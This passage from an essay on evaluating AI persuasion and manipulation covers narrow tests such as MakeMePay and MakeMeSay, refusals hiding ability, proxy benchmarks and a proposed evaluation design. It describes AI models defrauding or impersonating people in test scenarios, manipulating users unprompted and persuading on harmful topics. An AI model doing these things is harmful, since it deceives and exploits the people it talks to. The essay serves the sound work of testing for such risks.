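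Narrow tests are cheap and fast. A developer can run hundreds of rounds of MakeMePay without recruiting anyone, while Google DeepMind's study needed thousands of participants. OpenAI argues that companies now release models too often to rely on slow studies alone, so it runs automated tests on every covered model and saves expert investigations for cases that need them. Testing every version this way will catch some changes that a thorough annual study would miss.

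Narrow tests such as MakeMePay and MakeMeSay can also give repeatable rankings. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran part of each test twice, the two rankings of the fifteen models had a correlation of 0.84 on MakeMePay and 0.81 on MakeMeSay. A second judge produced almost the same MakeMeSay ranking as the first (correlation 0.99). A developer can therefore use such a test to compare a model with its predecessor, as long as nothing else changes. In one debate test, the rankings with and without a limit on message length had a correlation of only 0.21.

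Scores on the same test can differ between models because of refusals rather than ability. If Claude Fable 5.1's successor agreed to play MakeMeSay, its score could rise sharply from zero without any change in ability. A more capable model could also score lower because it refused more often. Developers can track changes in ability only if they count refusals separately.

The best argument for narrow tests is that an easy one can give early warning. A model that can't get $5 from a trusting, talkative target is unlikely to get $5,000 from a suspicious one, so failure is reassuring. Failure on such a test is more informative than success, the reverse of the usual case, because the test measures something that every dangerous model must be able to do. OpenAI says that some of its evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that passing them doesn't prove a model has reached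 it.

It is hard to know which scenario is easy. In the test about eating less meat, the models that did better with the easily persuaded listener tended to do worse with the stubborn one. A well-trained model may also decline most often to cheat a trusting target. Tests that are easy, such as holding a coherent conversation, no longer rule anything out, because leading models pass them all. An early-warning scenario needs evidence that models able to do the harder task also pass the easier one.

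### General capability as a proxy

A developer could reasonably track general benchmarks instead of running persuasion tests. Scores on general benchmarks correlate with one another far better than persuasion scores do, and they predict some kinds of persuasion well. The benchmarks also cost little to run. More capable models were better at defending false claims when researchers counted only the attempts where the models complied. If persuasive ability follows general capability and refusals hide it, a general benchmark could indicate hidden danger better than a manipulation test that the model refuses to take.

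Google DeepMind already uses general benchmarks and facts such as model size to help decide whether a new version has changed enough to need another full assessment. Models that were not at the frontier can go through the same check.

But persuasiveness can rise without any change in general capability. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model much more persuasive by adding software to choose among its replies. The underlying model was unchanged, so its general benchmark scores would have been too. Results from the persuasion tests also conflicted most for the strongest models, where developers would most want a proxy to work.

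A general benchmark can also miss capabilities gained through further training. Small amounts of practice produced large gains in several bargaining and persuasion experiments, but there is no reason to expect equal gains on a general benchmark. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company's 2025 framework in Fortune for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. A model trained to defraud people might not show such an increase on a general benchmark.

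Evaluators should therefore run new persuasion tests when a model's general capability scores jump. They should also run them when scores stay flat but the model's training, tools or permitted uses have changed.

### Could monitoring replace testing?

OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit, because a developer that watches real use can see things no laboratory test measures, such as which scams people attempt, how many accounts they run and whether anyone answers. The European Commission's AI Office suggested more modestly, at a meeting with developers in July 2026, that information from real use could complement pre-release evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

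Monitoring alone is unlikely to be enough, because it detects harm after it has begun and doesn't work on models that people download and run themselves. A developer may also see a thousand messages from a fraudster and never learn how many victims paid. Monitoring is more useful for choosing which scenarios to evaluate. If users keep trying to make a model impersonate landlords, for example, the next evaluation should test landlord impersonation.

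### A better design

The first step is to list the kinds of harm and write several scenarios for each. The table gives some possible examples.

| Type of harm | Example scenario | Outcome to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The model poses as a bank and asks for a payment | Share of a bonus handed over |
| Political manipulation | The model argues against a local policy with invented evidence | Opinion a month later, petitions signed |
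| Exploitative bargaining | The model sells a repair contract to someone who doesn't know the usual price | Price, and deals worse than no deal |
| Harmful advice | The model recommends the less suitable of two fictitious treatments | Treatment chosen, second opinion requested |
| Theft of secrets | The model poses as a colleague who has lost an access code | Whether the participant reveals the code |

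The developer would then draw scenarios at random within each type. This comes closer to meeting the assumption behind the prediction interval, and it stops the developer from choosing, perhaps unconsciously, the scenarios where the model looks safest. All the outcomes except the opinion measure are actions, because the versions of a model that change the most minds aren't always the ones that get people to act.

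A dangerous-capability evaluation should include bargaining, because a test that counts manipulative tactics can miss the harm a model does there. A model might get a confused customer to pay three times the going rate by opening high and conceding slowly, without ever lying or appealing to fear. The evaluation should record the model's share of the surplus, the rate of agreement, and how often people accept deals beyond their own reservation price. It should also test the model as a buyer, since an agent that buys for its user can harm that user by conceding too much.

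Some scenarios should stay secret, because a developer that reuses the same ones may inadvertently train models to recognise and refuse them. An outside evaluator could withhold a third of the scenarios and ask the developer to predict the results before running them. Good predictions would justify some confidence about other untested scenarios of the same kind, while poor ones would show that the public results don't generalize even to similar scenarios.

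The evaluation should test the model again after further training on the task. The developer would take a version of the model that rarely refuses, train it on some of the scenarios, and test it on the others. If its score rose sharply, the original low score would be weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve, at least if users can fine-tune the model or download its weights. If a serious attempt at training produced no gain, that would be better evidence of a real limit than any result from prompting alone.

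Reports should give efficacy, propensity and refusals separately. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend this for refusals, and Akbulut and colleagues recommend it for efficacy and propensity. Suppose one model refuses 90% of requests to defraud someone and gets the money in 60% of the remaining attempts, while another refuses nothing and succeeds 6% of the time. Both succeed on 6% of all requests, but someone who gets around the first model's refusals has a tool for fraud that succeeds ten times as often as the second model. Neither the refusal rate nor the success rate shows propensity, meaning how often a model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to. Measuring that requires a separate test with ordinary instructions.

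Finally, the conclusion should state the conditions it covers. For example, a developer could report that, with refusals removed and after two weeks of extra training, the model raised payments by at most 4 percentage points in six fraud scenarios, among British adults who had agreed to a ten-minute text chat. Readers could then see that the result doesn't cover phone calls, teenagers or a month of daily conversation. Concluding that "the model is not dangerously persuasive" would claim too much. Regulators can ask for the same details. Dementaviciute and colleagues suggest that regulators ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals.

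### Costs and ethical limits

An evaluation can sometimes cover more domains without more participants. Suppose that a developer can recruit 12,000 people, half of them for control groups, that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that true effects vary between domains with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With 4,000 people in each of three domains, the prediction for a new domain has a margin of error of about 17 points. With 1,000 people in each of twelve domains, that margin falls to about 8 points. Estimates within each domain would be less precise, with the margin of error rising from 1.5 points to 3.1.

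Each new domain needs its own materials, outcome measures and ethical review, which is expensive. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work by the AI Office and the Commission's research service on how evaluations can be informative without becoming an excessive burden. Evaluators can limit the cost by running automated tests on every version and reserving human studies for models that are new, much more capable or meant for a sensitive use. Simulated listeners can help choose scenarios, but claims about people should be based on human studies.

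Some of the most important scenarios can't ethically be tested on people. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. They put little money at stake and explained the study's deceptions afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz. Researchers shouldn't have a model try to recruit volunteers for a terrorist group or talk a depressed person out of treatment. They can instead measure whether a model attempts such persuasion, and test how well it persuades people with harmless requests that call for similar tactics. One earlier study, cited by Dementaviciute and colleagues, took the first approach and found that models often tried to persuade people on harmful topics where they would have refused direct help. Ethical limits also prevent researchers from fully testing how well success with harmless requests generalizes to harmful ones.

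Further training creates its own risk, because it leaves the developer with a model trained to manipulate. The developer would have to guard the model's weights as closely as those of any other dangerous model, limit who can use it, and delete it after the test. Publishing the training method would help other evaluators, but also fraudsters. An outside evaluator could check the method in private and publish only the results, though readers would then have to trust the evaluator.
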